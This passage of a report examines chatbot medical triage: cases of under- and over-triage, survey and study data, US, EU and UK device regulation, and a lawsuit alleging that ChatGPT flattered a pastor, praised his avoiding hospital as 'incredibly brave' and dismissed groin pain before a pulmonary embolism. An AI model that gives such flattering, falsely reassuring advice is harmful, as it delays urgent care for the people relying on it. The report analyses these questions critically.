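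A second case is much less well documented. The OECD's *ChatGPT's Misleading Medical Advice Delays Cancer Diagnosis* (2025), a short AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, concerns a 37-year-old Irish man with a sore throat. ChatGPT told him that cancer was unlikely, he put off seeing a doctor, and months later he learned that he had late-stage oesophageal cancer. Cancer is unlikely in a man of that age with a sore throat, so the chatbot may have been right about the odds, but he needed advice to see a doctor if the symptoms didn't go away. The entry doesn't include enough information to judge whether an earlier diagnosis would have changed his prognosis.

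The Florida lawsuit over a pulmonary embolism also alleges a delay, but no court has tested that claim yet. Some other well-known harms aren't triage errors. For example, HT World's *Journal warns against using ChatGPT for health* (2025) describes a man who poisoned himself by taking sodium bromide for three months after asking ChatGPT about cutting out table salt.

### Cases in which a chatbot prompted timely care

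*Overcoming Normalcy Bias in Acute Myocardial Infarction* (Ikeda, Oyamada and Hayashi, 2026) describes a man in Japan in his early sixties who developed chest discomfort, pain in his lower teeth and a cold sweat in August 2025. He thought the symptoms came from a dental problem or tiredness. They began at about 11:40, and around five minutes later a chatbot told him to contact emergency services immediately. He asked twice more and got the same answer. At 11:51 he told his family to call, and by 13:35 doctors had reopened a coronary artery that was 99% blocked.

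Ikeda and colleagues say the chatbot's blunt instruction overcame the patient's tendency to explain his symptoms away. That is plausible, but he had hesitated for only about five minutes before asking the chatbot, and he might have called an ambulance soon anyway.

Alami's report describes a 15-year-old boy who was alone at home with sudden severe pain in one testicle and reluctant to disturb his family. ChatGPT told him to get urgent medical help. He reached hospital within about two hours, and surgeons saved the testicle. The chatbot's influence seems more likely here, because embarrassment often keeps boys from telling anyone. Even so, Alami and colleagues cite audit data in which about 73% of boys with torsion reached hospital within six hours, most of them presumably without asking a chatbot.

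### Why cases don't give a rate

We don't know how many people asked a chatbot about similar symptoms, so we can't calculate a rate. The count of cases is also incomplete, because a doctor can report a chatbot's role only if the patient mentions it. In *Assessing the Use, Impact, and Perspectives of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of health consumers in Saudi Arabia, 66.3% of the 383 people who answered the question had not told their doctor that they used AI.

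The reported cases are also unusual, because journals publish novel cases and people share dramatic ones. TechRadar's *We almost let my dad sleep through a stroke*, for instance, retells a viral Reddit post about a family whom ChatGPT persuaded to get emergency help. People rarely post about a chatbot that correctly told them to stay home with a cold, and the death of a patient who stayed home after false reassurance may also go unreported.

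We also can't know what would have happened in each case without the chatbot. For example, the Swiss man might or might not have gone to hospital a day earlier if he hadn't used ChatGPT.

### How often people say they changed their plans

In the Saudi survey, 22.3% of participants said they had postponed a doctor's visit because AI reassured them, and a similar share, 25.3%, said they had sought care because AI recommended it.

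Raynes and Maese report that 14% of Americans who had recently used AI for health information skipped a visit in the past 30 days because of it, and that 11% had received advice they believed was unsafe. They estimate that the 14% represents about 14 million adults. That would require around 100 million recent users, but they also report that only a quarter of adults, roughly 67 million people, have ever used an AI tool or chatbot for health information. The estimate may be higher because it includes people who read AI summaries in search results. Given the mismatch, the percentage is safer to rely on than the total.

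Neither survey checked whether the visits were needed, so we can't assume that every skipped visit was missed care. In KFF's poll, 58% of people who had used AI for physical health later followed up with a doctor, but many of the others may never have needed one. People also ignore advice for nonmedical reasons. *Health-Related Generative AI Use Alongside and Beyond Professional Care*, an analysis of Reddit posts, describes a user who, because of a workers' compensation claim, hesitated to follow ChatGPT's advice to go to the emergency room.

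### What patients did after using a symptom app

Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues (2026), in *From Advice to Action*, tracked where adults went for care after using Ada's symptom checker in the app of CUF, Portugal's largest private health network, between November 2023 and October 2024. Participants said what care they planned to seek, once before the assessment and again after reading its report. The team then checked CUF's records for visits over the next 14 days and emailed people who had none.

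The study enrolled 1,470 people and established what 721 of them did. For 717 of these, the team also knew the original plan:

| Type of care | Planned before using the app | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | 13.4% | 21.2% |
| Specialist | 49.7% | 29.8% |
| Primary care | 16.3% | 42.1% |
| Home or pharmacist | 7.7% | 6.8% |
| Unsure | 13.0% | n/a |

Cotte and colleagues' figures show that emergency visits rose from 96 planned to 152 made, although they write in their discussion that visits fell. Of the 96 people who had planned an emergency visit, 37 went elsewhere, but another 93 who had planned something else or were unsure ended up in the emergency department.

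Many of the extra visits were probably worthwhile. A panel of physicians rated 95 of 132 emergency visits (72%) as appropriate, and 54 of those 95 were by people who hadn't planned to go. But the standard was generous, since 40 of the 95 qualified based on the patient receiving hospital tests, treatment or admission, not on the panel judging the visit clinically justified. The panel could rate 29 of the people who had planned an emergency visit but went elsewhere, and decided that 27 had not needed one. The other two had pneumonia and a suspected wrist fracture, and the app had told both to seek emergency care.

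Outside the emergency department, 29.8% of people's initial plans were for an appropriate level of care, compared with 64.4% of their actual visits. Immediately after the advice, appropriate plans had risen only from 30.0% to 35.3% among the 363 people with ratings from before and after it, and plans to see a specialist had become slightly more common. The move to primary care came later, once the app had shown people appointments they could book. The booking links may therefore have mattered more than the advice, but the team had no data on who clicked them.

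The study had no control group, so some of the change may reflect illnesses getting better or worse over two weeks. CUF invited 33,746 people, and the outcome is known for 721 of them, about 2%. Participants had to share their report with a CUF doctor, which favoured people who already wanted care, and they were told not to use the app in an emergency.

The German research ministry funded the work through an EU programme. *ESSENCE is a Quality Improvement Study*, Ada Health's copy of the trial registration, also lists industry funding. Six of the eleven authors work for Ada and four for CUF. An Ada employee ran the statistical analysis, and a CUF statistician audited it.

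We would learn little about ChatGPT from this study even if it had no flaws. Ada asks structured questions about symptoms, and CUF's patients could book a same-day appointment as soon as they finished answering, whereas most people who ask a general chatbot get neither.

### What a needless visit costs

A patient who makes an unnecessary emergency visit pays for it, waits for hours and often worries that night. The visit can also lead to tests that find harmless abnormalities, which then need more tests. Someone who used a chatbot to avoid a medical bill, and then has to pay for a needless visit, may ignore the next warning even if it is correct.

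The burden of unnecessary visits on hospitals depends on how sick the extra patients are. In the Portuguese study, emergency staff classed only 8.1% of the inappropriate visits as urgent, compared with 33.7% of the appropriate ones. Most patients who visit unnecessarily would therefore wait behind sicker patients without delaying them much, but they would still take up staff time and lengthen one another's wait.

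Good advice can reduce this burden. Scoop's *Healthline Reduces Pressure On Emergency Departments* reports that New Zealand's free nurse line prevents nearly 23,000 unnecessary emergency visits a year. The figure comes from the line's operator and may be unreliable if it is based on what callers say they would otherwise have done, because only 41% of the Portuguese participants did what they had planned. Chatbots may also prevent some unnecessary care. In the Gallup survey, 19% of recent users said AI had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures.

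### How accurate are nurse lines?

People who don't ask a chatbot might search the web, ring a nurse, wait, or go without care. In the Oxford trial, people who mostly searched the web chose where to seek care about as well as chatbot users did. Nurse lines are harder to match, though nurses also make mistakes.

*Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage*, a Danish study of out-of-hours calls, found that nurses under-triaged 3.7% of calls and GPs 7.3%, but nurses were about twice as likely to over-triage. These rates exclude errors that the assessors considered mild, so they would be higher under the stricter scoring used in most chatbot tests.

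Error rates for telephone triage rise steeply among sicker patients. According to *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care*, a systematic review found out-of-hours telephone triage safe for 97% of all patients, 89% of those with high urgency and only 46% in studies of high-risk groups. The same article cites a study in which nurses judged urgency correctly in 69% of cases and underestimated it in 19%. It would therefore be unfair to compare ChatGPT Health's 52% miss rate on two emergencies with a nurse line's 3% error rate across all callers.

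Nurses can also correct their software, a safeguard that someone using a chatbot alone doesn't have. *Accuracy of telephone triage in patients suspected of transient ischaemic attack* found that a Dutch decision tool was poor to moderate at judging the urgency of possible strokes, and that safety improved when nurses overruled it.

Nurse lines also have a longer safety record than chatbots, for which nobody has comparable outcome data. *Nurse-Led Telephone Triage in Contemporary Healthcare* reports that several systematic reviews found no apparent increase in deaths or hospital admissions when nurses had suitable protocols and decision support, although most of the evidence is observational.

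### An illustrative estimate

With so many steps unmeasured, any total is a guess, but a simple calculation shows which unknowns matter most. Suppose that people ask a chatbot one million questions about whether to seek care. Let e be the share that concern an emergency, u the share of emergencies that the chatbot under-triages, and c the share of users who do what it tells them. The number of people with an emergency who follow advice that isn't urgent enough is then

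1,000,000 × e × u × c

Take u as 25%, close to the average for urgent cases when Hua and colleagues gave the models a triage prompt. The result for different values of e and c is:

| Share of questions that are emergencies | 20% follow the advice | 40% follow it | 80% follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 5% | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 15% | 7,500 | 15,000 | 30,000 |

The largest figure is 60 times the smallest, and the evidence barely narrows the range. Ada recommended emergency care or an ambulance to 16.7% of people who completed an assessment in the CUF app. This is probably too high for e, since symptom checkers tend to be cautious. In the German trial, wrong advice from ChatGPT changed the minds of about 39% of the people who had first chosen correctly, which gives a rough guide to c.

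These figures also overstate the harm that the chatbot adds, because some of these people would have stayed home anyway. Let m be the share of emergencies that people would miss without the chatbot. If they are equally likely to follow reassuring and alarming advice, the change in missed emergencies is

1,000,000 × e × c × (u − m)

Laypeople in Kopka and colleagues' review missed about 32% of emergencies. Suppose a million people consult a chatbot, 5% of them have an emergency (e), and 40% of those follow its advice (c). If the chatbot misses 25% of emergencies (u), 5,000 people follow bad advice, but 1,400 fewer emergencies are missed than if the same people had relied on their own judgment. If it misses 52%, the Mount Sinai headline figure, 4,000 more are missed. If those people would otherwise have called a nurse line that misses 11% of emergencies, even the chatbot with the 25% miss rate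 adds 2,800 missed emergencies.

Chatbots increase delayed care only if they miss more emergencies than whatever people would otherwise have relied on. They increase unnecessary visits only if they recommend them more often than users would have made them on their own. The number of people who follow the advice affects how large these changes are, but not whether they are increases or decreases.

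OpenAI's weekly user totals cover health questions of every kind, so scaling these results up to those totals would be a mistake. A missed emergency also doesn't always lead to lasting harm, as the Japanese stroke data show.

### What data would replace the assumptions

Developers already hold the conversations needed to estimate e and u. Clinicians could review a random sample, judge how urgent each case was, and compare their judgments with the chatbot's advice. Symptomate's maker has done part of this. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* analyses 116,890 assessments from 2025, some through a questionnaire and some through a chatbot, and records both the recommended level of care and what users said they would do next. But the recommended level is the tool's own assessment, and the Portuguese study found only fair agreement between what people intended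 to do after using the app and what they did.

Measuring c properly would require linking users' conversations, with their permission, to medical records from every hospital they might use. Cotte and colleagues could not see admissions to public hospitals, where many CUF patients go to avoid a large deposit, so they probably missed some of the most serious outcomes.

Estimating m requires a comparison group. Researchers could randomly offer people with new symptoms a chatbot, a nurse line or neither, and then count late emergency care and needless visits in each group. Because emergencies are rare, the trial would need many thousands of participants. A cheaper start would be for emergency departments to ask every arriving patient when the symptoms began, whether they had consulted a chatbot, and what it told them. That would miss people who never reached hospital, but it would show how many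 emergency patients had consulted a chatbot, a denominator the case reports lack.

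## When does the law treat symptom advice from a chatbot as a medical device?

Whether software counts as a medical device depends mainly on what its maker says it is for, its "intended purpose" ("intended use" in American law). The same advice about a cough can therefore come from a regulated device or an unregulated chatbot. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers software that gives patients medical recommendations to be a device. But it chooses not to enforce the rules against simple symptom checkers, and it hasn't said which chatbot functions count as devices. European and British law cover dedicated symptom checkers more firmly, but a general-purpose chatbot can fall outside both.

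### How intended purpose works

Before asking how accurate a product is, a regulator picks out a particular function, because one app can do many things and only some of them may be medical. It then uses the label, instructions and advertising to work out what the maker intends that function to do. If that purpose is on the legal list, which includes diagnosing and treating disease, the function is a device unless an exception applies. The regulator then assesses how risky the device is, which determines how much evidence the maker must produce.

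A chatbot that answers a message about chest tightness plainly has a medical purpose if its maker advertises it as a way to find out whether you need an emergency department. If the maker instead advertises a general assistant that also writes emails, and the terms of use say that it doesn't replace a doctor, the maker can argue that it has no medical purpose, even if it gives the same reply. Some products fall between these two, such as those offered to help people understand lab results, prepare for appointments or sleep better. Many people will use them as advertised, but someone preparing for an appointment can also ask whether the appointment can wait.

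A disclaimer helps a chatbot's maker but doesn't settle whether the chatbot is a medical device. US federal regulations define intended use as the objective intent of those responsible for the labelling, which the FDA can infer from their statements, the product's design and the circumstances of its sale. OpenAI said that ChatGPT Health wasn't for diagnosis, but it had physicians help shape how urgently the product sends people to a clinician, which looks a lot like designing a triage function. OpenAI could reply that any responsible chatbot should tell someone with signs of a heart attack to call an ambulance, and that it would be perverse if this precaution turned a general product into a medical device. That objection is fair, and a test based on intent doesn't easily resolve it.

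### What the Cures Act excludes

The US definition of a device covers products intended for diagnosing disease or other conditions, or for curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. The FDA reads this definition broadly enough to include triage advice, although it doesn't mention triage. Advice such as "see a doctor within 48 hours" rests on a judgement about what might be wrong, even if one could argue that it diagnoses nothing.

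In 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act took some decision-support software out of the definition. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on January 29, explains the four conditions that software must meet:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from lab instruments, or patterns from sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines.
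3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets that professional check the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

A chatbot advising a patient fails the third condition, and it can't meet the fourth because the exclusion relies on a trained professional to check the advice and none is there. The FDA likewise states in the guidance that software functions that make recommendations to patients or caregivers "meet the definition of a device". A chatbot that interprets data from a connected watch may also fail the first condition, since the FDA counts repeated measurements over time as a pattern, though generally not a single blood pressure reading.

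Urgent decisions usually remain regulated even when a doctor reads the output. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the rules against software that gives a doctor a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events, but it does intend to enforce them against software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours. It makes a similar distinction between choosing a care pathway for chronic back pain and choosing one for acute back pain after an injury. Deciding whether someone needs an emergency department now is closer to the urgent decision in each pair.

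The January guidance, which the FDA issued on January 6 and made a minor correction to on January 29, loosened some rules for software used by professionals but didn't change the position of software for patients. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, had argued that the FDA's 2022 version imposed conditions that the statute didn't require. The new version lets software for professionals offer a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate.

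### Why "wellness" doesn't fit symptom advice

The Cures Act also excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA goes further in *General Wellness* (2026), issued on January 6, by promising not to examine whether low-risk wellness products are devices. This policy covers claims about things like weight, fitness, stress and sleep, as well as claims that a healthy lifestyle may help people live well with certain chronic conditions, such as type 2 diabetes.

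Symptom advice is hard to fit into this policy. The FDA rules out any product whose labelling, advertising, interface or functionality refers to specific diseases or prompts specific clinical action. It does allow a product such as a fitness app to say that seeing a professional may be helpful when a reading falls outside the range for wellness use, as long as the notice doesn't name a disease, call the reading abnormal or recommend treatment. A chatbot that tells a user with a fever and a cough that they could have pneumonia and should see a doctor within 48 hours refers to a specific disease and prompts specific clinical action.

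The policy's separate test for low risk would exclude few symptom chatbots. A product fails it if it pierces the skin, is implanted, or involves a technology that may be unsafe without specific controls, such as lasers or radiation. A chatbot does neither of the first two, and its makers would say that it doesn't involve such a technology. The intended purpose of symptom advice therefore keeps it out of the wellness category. The FDA also notes that coverage by the policy doesn't establish that a product is safe or effective.

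### The rule the FDA chooses not to enforce

A product can be a medical device without anyone reviewing it. The FDA's *Does Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications Guidance Apply?* describes "enforcement discretion", meaning the agency doesn't intend to enforce the requirements at this time. Its examples include software that uses a checklist of common symptoms to give possible conditions and advice on when to consult a professional, and software that uses a symptom questionnaire to recommend the most appropriate type of health care facility.

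The second example describes self-triage. An American company can therefore release a questionnaire-based symptom checker without showing the FDA how often it tells people with emergencies to stay home.

It's unclear whether this leniency extends to chatbots. A developer can test the routes through a fixed questionnaire, but not every conversation people might have with a chatbot. A developer could argue that its chatbot performs the same function as a questionnaire, while the FDA could argue that the risks are different. The FDA could also narrow its list, since enforcement discretion is a policy, not a statutory exemption.

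### What the FDA has said about chatbots since January

MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots don't currently fall under FDA oversight. This describes practice accurately, but it is hard to reconcile with the FDA's own statement about software that advises patients. The most likely explanation is that the FDA accepts that general chatbots have no medical purpose, or at least hasn't chosen to contest that. The FDA does not appear to have publicly acted against a general chatbot over symptom advice.

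A spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that used generative AI. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) seems to contradict this, citing an UpDoc product cleared in December 2025 as a device with a language-model function. But Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get FDA clearance, also describes the product as having a conversational interface that runs a fixed protocol. On either account, the FDA doesn't seem to have cleared a chatbot that determines how urgently a patient needs care without following a fixed protocol.

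On August 18, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. It sorts software functions by how far they direct or take action and how serious the consequences of a wrong output could be. According to Innolitics, the paper's low-risk examples include suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy, while advice on whether to go to the emergency department for chest pain is rated high-risk, even though both only provide information. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the FDA is considering whether tools for patients carry more risk because patients may be less able to judge whether an answer is reliable.

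Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the FDA is considering both under-triage and over-triage as risks. The FDA also suggests that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make advice less directive. In triage, those words can be the advice, and telling someone with a suspected stroke to talk to their doctor is under-triage. A conversation may also start with general information and become more directive as it goes on, so the first reply may be a poor guide to how to classify the product.

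All this would matter a great deal if the FDA applied it to consumer chatbots, but the discussion paper doesn't commit the agency to anything. The accompanying web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is not guidance, changes no policy, and doesn't address whether the FDA would need new legal powers. The most important question for ChatGPT is which generative AI functions are devices at all. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the paper doesn't discuss this, although it does discuss how to assess devices.

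Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. For AI devices more broadly, the FDA issued a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years later. The comment period for the new paper closed on October 19. Two weeks later, Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, providers and companies had submitted hundreds of comments.

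### The European Union: Rule 11 and the AI Act

The EU's Medical Device Regulation defines a product's intended purpose by what the maker states in the label, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation. The Regulation's list of medical purposes is longer than the American one and includes prediction and prognosis. But its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start, state that neither general-purpose software, even when used in health care, nor software for lifestyle and well-being is a medical device. The Regulation therefore probably doesn't cover a general chatbot whose maker makes no medical claims for it.

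Rule 11 of the EU Medical Device Regulation sets the risk class for software that counts as a medical device. Software that provides information used for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa at least. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. From class IIa upwards, a notified body, which is an independent certification company, must assess the product before sale.

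Read literally, Rule 11 could put almost any triage tool in class III, because a missed asthma attack can kill. Official EU guidance is less strict, because under it the class also depends on how much the decision relies on the software and how ill the intended users are. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the Regulation to relax Rule 11.

The AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Its list of high-risk uses includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" and software that ranks emergency calls and dispatches ambulances. An AI system that is itself a medical device also counts as high-risk if a notified body has to assess it, so a class IIa symptom checker that uses AI would qualify even if it doesn't handle emergencies.

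The triage category probably doesn't cover someone asking ChatGPT about chest pain at home, because it sits among tools that emergency services use and depends on what the provider intends the system to do. It is less clear whether the category covers a chatbot sold specifically to tell people whether they need an emergency department. If a hospital offered a general chatbot to patients for emergency triage, the hospital could itself become the provider of a high-risk system, with the duties that entails. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models include documentation and, for the most capable models, assessment of systemic risks, but they don't require a test of how well a model triages patients.

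Under the original timetable, the high-risk rules would apply to the listed uses from August 2, 2026, and to AI in medical devices a year later. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 at the latest. Under this proposal, sellers of triage systems would not yet have to comply with these rules in December 2026.

OpenAI gave no reason in its announcement of ChatGPT Health for leaving out the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Device law is a plausible reason, because it is harder for OpenAI to claim that a branded health product is general-purpose software. Data protection is another, since all three have strict rules on health records. People in those countries could still describe their symptoms to ordinary ChatGPT.

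### The United Kingdom: a similar test with lighter checks

In a 2023 blog post, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, said that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to count as a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims for it. The agency considered a model likely to count as one if a developer builds, adapts or directs it towards medical purposes. The EU's position is similar.

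Symptom checkers that count as devices often face lighter requirements in Great Britain than in the EU. Great Britain's device regulations date from 2002 and still follow older EU directives, which have no equivalent of Rule 11. Many symptom checkers can therefore fall into class I, where the maker declares that its own product complies and no outside body assesses it before sale. (Northern Ireland follows the EU rules.) The MHRA has said it wants to move more software into higher classes. In September 2025 it set up a national commission on regulating AI in health care, whose recommendations were due in 2026.

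### One reply from three products

Suppose a patient has been wheezing for 12 hours and their inhaler is only partly helping. They describe this to three products: a general chatbot, a chatbot that its maker brands as a health product, and a symptom checker that a notified body has certified in the EU. Each replies "see a doctor within 48 hours".

| Product | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
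|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | Status unsettled, no FDA review in practice | Probably not a device if the maker claims no medical purpose | Unlikely to be a device |
| Branded health chatbot | Good case for calling it a device, but the FDA hasn't ruled | Probably a device if promoted for deciding when to seek care, class IIa or above | Probably a device on the same facts, possibly class I |
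| Certified symptom checker | Probably a device, but the FDA may not enforce the rules | A device that an outside body has assessed | A device, which can generally be sold on its EU certificate |

The patient faces the same danger in every case, but only the certified symptom checker is certain to have had an outside assessment, which European law required. If its maker launched it in the United States, the FDA might not require anything.

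Whether the branded chatbot counts as a medical device depends on details that few users would notice. A company can more easily present "understand your test results" as information than "know when to see a doctor", yet both could appear above the same text box. OpenAI's July redesign, which brought health records into ordinary chats, also makes it harder to distinguish a branded health chatbot from a general one.

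### Would stricter rules do more good than harm?

Supporters of light regulation argue that delay also harms patients. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a framework poorly calibrated in either direction could delay access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber, which represents device makers and model developers among others, supports the two-axis idea but wants the FDA to leave out software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device. Innolitics argues that studies before launch test only one fixed version of a product and can bankrupt a small company, whereas monitoring after launch catches failures that nobody could have predicted. The FDA's press release on the discussion paper (2026) also linked it to the Trump administration's aim of getting innovative medical products to market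 faster.

The access argument assumes that chatbots miss fewer emergencies than whatever their users would otherwise rely on, but nobody has properly measured whether they do. A company making this argument would need triage data that light regulation lets it avoid collecting.

Critics of the current position want regulators to look beyond what makers claim. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she considers commercial chatbots one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI for health. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not their makers market them for health. The Mount Sinai study, whatever the merits of its methods, supports the critics in one respect, because outside researchers found the missed asthma attacks after people had started using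 the product.

The focus on intended purpose also gives companies a reason to be vague about what their chatbots are for. A company that promises accurate triage and publishes its error rates declares a medical purpose, but one that promises nothing may avoid device law altogether, even if its chatbot gives the same replies. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" and that nobody wants to be the guinea pig. She was talking about the industry in general, but the incentive is at least as strong for triage.

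Judging products by how people use them would remove that incentive but create other problems. People also use search engines to decide whether to see a doctor, and few would want to require FDA approval for them. A chatbot company facing device rules might block health questions, which would leave some users to guess. A narrower approach would treat only the chatbot's triage function as a device. American law already allows this in principle, because the FDA can assess one function of a product that has several. Separating triage from ordinary conversation would be hard, though, because a user can move from one to the other in a single message.

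Regulating a chatbot as a device wouldn't guarantee good advice. Symptom checkers have been regulated as devices for years, mostly under the lighter requirements, and Kopka and colleagues' review still found huge differences in accuracy between apps. A chatbot that isn't regulated as a device may still be subject to state licensing and disclosure statutes, or to a lawsuit.

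## Can a patient hold the developer liable?

Nobody knows yet. The lawsuit by the Florida man who says ChatGPT discouraged him from getting treatment before a pulmonary embolism is probably the closest thing to a test case. It depends on questions that California law hasn't settled, such as whether a chatbot counts as a product. Even if he wins on those questions, he will have to prove that the advice delayed his care or caused his blood clots, and some facts in his own complaint make both hard to prove. A new EU directive settles some of the legal questions in patients' favour, but only for products marketed after December 9, 2026.

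### What Scott Winters alleges

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court in July 2026. His complaint, Tech Justice Law's *Scott Winters v. OpenAI, Inc*, consists of allegations. His lawyers chose which of several hundred messages to quote, so the full record may look different.

Winters alleges that he had been ill since 2022 and felt that doctors were dismissing him. He began using ChatGPT, then running the GPT-4o model, in June 2024. When he asked that October why his thigh went numb, it listed possible causes, explained when to seek care and told him to consult a health care provider. By February 2025 it was interpreting his prostate test results without that advice and offering to help with a treatment plan. In March it gave him a dosing schedule for two supplements. His lawyers include a graph that they say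 shows disclaimers becoming rarer as he relied on the chatbot more.

On June 4, 2025, he had a dizzy spell at home. Four days later, a worse one forced him to abandon a sermon. Emergency staff examined him and said he appeared stable. ChatGPT then told him he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control things like blood pressure, and assured him that resting in his recliner was right. On June 10 he was too dizzy to walk and crawled to the bathroom. He sent ChatGPT a photograph showing how far he had to go to get back to his chair, and it explained how to scoot across the floor but didn't tell him to get medical help.

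Winters spent most of the next month in the recliner. He alleges that ChatGPT advised him to stay "recliner-bound" and told him his condition wouldn't count as serious until he had at least 8 to 10 more episodes. It often framed this advice in terms of his faith. When he mentioned that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to the hospital, it called his choice "incredibly brave".

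Hours before the embolism, Winters told ChatGPT he had twinges around his body and tenderness in his groin, and asked whether he should go to the hospital. ChatGPT replied that the tenderness was "very likely another minor piece of the long story" of his gut and pelvic problems. On the morning of July 13, he had severe chest pain and shortness of breath, and called 911. Doctors found massive clots in both lungs. One doctor wrote that Winters didn't have dysautonomia.

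If this account is accurate, the reply about his groin was a serious under-triage. A clot in a deep vein of the leg or pelvis can cause groin pain, and a man who has barely moved for five weeks is at high risk of one.

In a statement to Futurism, quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice*, OpenAI said that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care, diagnosis or treatment. It also said that treating chatbots as the only explanation for people's medical decisions oversimplifies the issue. The first point resembles the intended-purpose argument in device law, but it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI inviting people to upload their health records. The second point is about causation and is the more serious threat to Winters's case.

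### Did the advice delay his care, or cause the clots?

Winters's lawyers make two arguments about causation. The first is that ChatGPT's reassurance kept him away from doctors who would have found and treated the clots. The second is that the clots formed because ChatGPT told him to keep still.

To prove his claim about the delay, Winters needs to show that he would have gone to hospital if ChatGPT had told him to, that doctors would have found a clot, and that treatment would have prevented the embolism or made it much milder. He asked whether he should go, which suggests he was open to it. But he had resisted when relatives and people at his church urged him to get care, and his wife is a registered nurse. His lawyers argue that he resisted because ChatGPT had taught him to discount other people's advice. OpenAI can answer that he already distrusted doctors after years of feeling dismissed.

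Doctors' chances of finding a clot would have depended on when he went. His doctors said a series of smaller embolisms had possibly caused his earlier symptoms, in which case a scan in June might have caught them. That possibility isn't enough by itself, since California courts generally require a medical cause to be more likely than not. If the case relies only on the groin message, doctors would have had just a few hours to act, and ordinary blood thinners stop clots from growing but don't dissolve them quickly.

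The steps also multiply:

P(harm avoided) = P(he goes) × P(doctors find a clot, if he goes) × P(treatment works, if they find one)

If each of the three steps is 75% likely, multiplying the probabilities gives about 42%, so the whole sequence is less likely than not even though each step is more likely than not. A jury may not reason this way, but an expert witness for OpenAI could make this argument.

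The argument about immobility is simpler. Winters needs to show that the advice kept him in the recliner and that sitting there caused the clots. His doctors concluded that the embolism developed because of a lack of mobility, which supports the second point. The first is harder to show because he also alleges that dizziness mainly confined him to the recliner and that he could hardly move around his home without feeling faint, so he might have sat there for weeks without any advice. His best reply is that a doctor would have told him to keep his legs moving, or would have considered a blood thinner, while ChatGPT praised him for staying still. He only has to prove that the advice was a substantial factor, not the sole cause.

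The two accounts are also in tension. If small clots were already causing the dizziness on June 4, immobility didn't cause those clots, although it could have caused later ones. If there were no clots until he had been sitting still for weeks, the reassurance in early June didn't delay their treatment. Winters can argue both in the alternative, and it is medically plausible that small clots came first and immobility then made things much worse.

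Only the story about the delay concerns triage. In the other, treatment advice caused the harm, and that advice would have been dangerous even if ChatGPT had judged the urgency of every symptom correctly.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Winters's first two claims rely on strict liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. This would greatly help patients because they wouldn't have to prove what a careful AI company would have done. But courts developed the rule for physical goods and have been reluctant to apply it to ideas.

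The most relevant precedent is Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), which does not involve the Winters who used ChatGPT. Two people ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court applying California law held that the book's contents were not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. But the court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. It also suggested that software might be a product if it fails to do what its designers intended. ChatGPT's reply to Winters was text, like the book's contents, but it was computed from his symptoms, which makes it somewhat more like a technical tool.

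Later decisions differ on product claims. In Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), the judge dismissed strict-liability claims against social media companies but let negligence claims go ahead. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida was more receptive to product claims in a suit against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide. She treated the chatbot app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed.

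This distinction explains why Winters's lawyers emphasize memory and flattery. It could also make an ordinary triage error harder to sue over than his case. Suppose a chatbot with no memory and no flattering manner tells someone with a dangerous asthma attack to see a doctor within 48 hours. The patient's complaint would be about the content of one reply, which a court could treat as an idea rather than a design. The patient could answer that a system that misjudges urgency is malfunctioning, like a faulty chart, but no settled rule requires a court to agree.

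### Defective design

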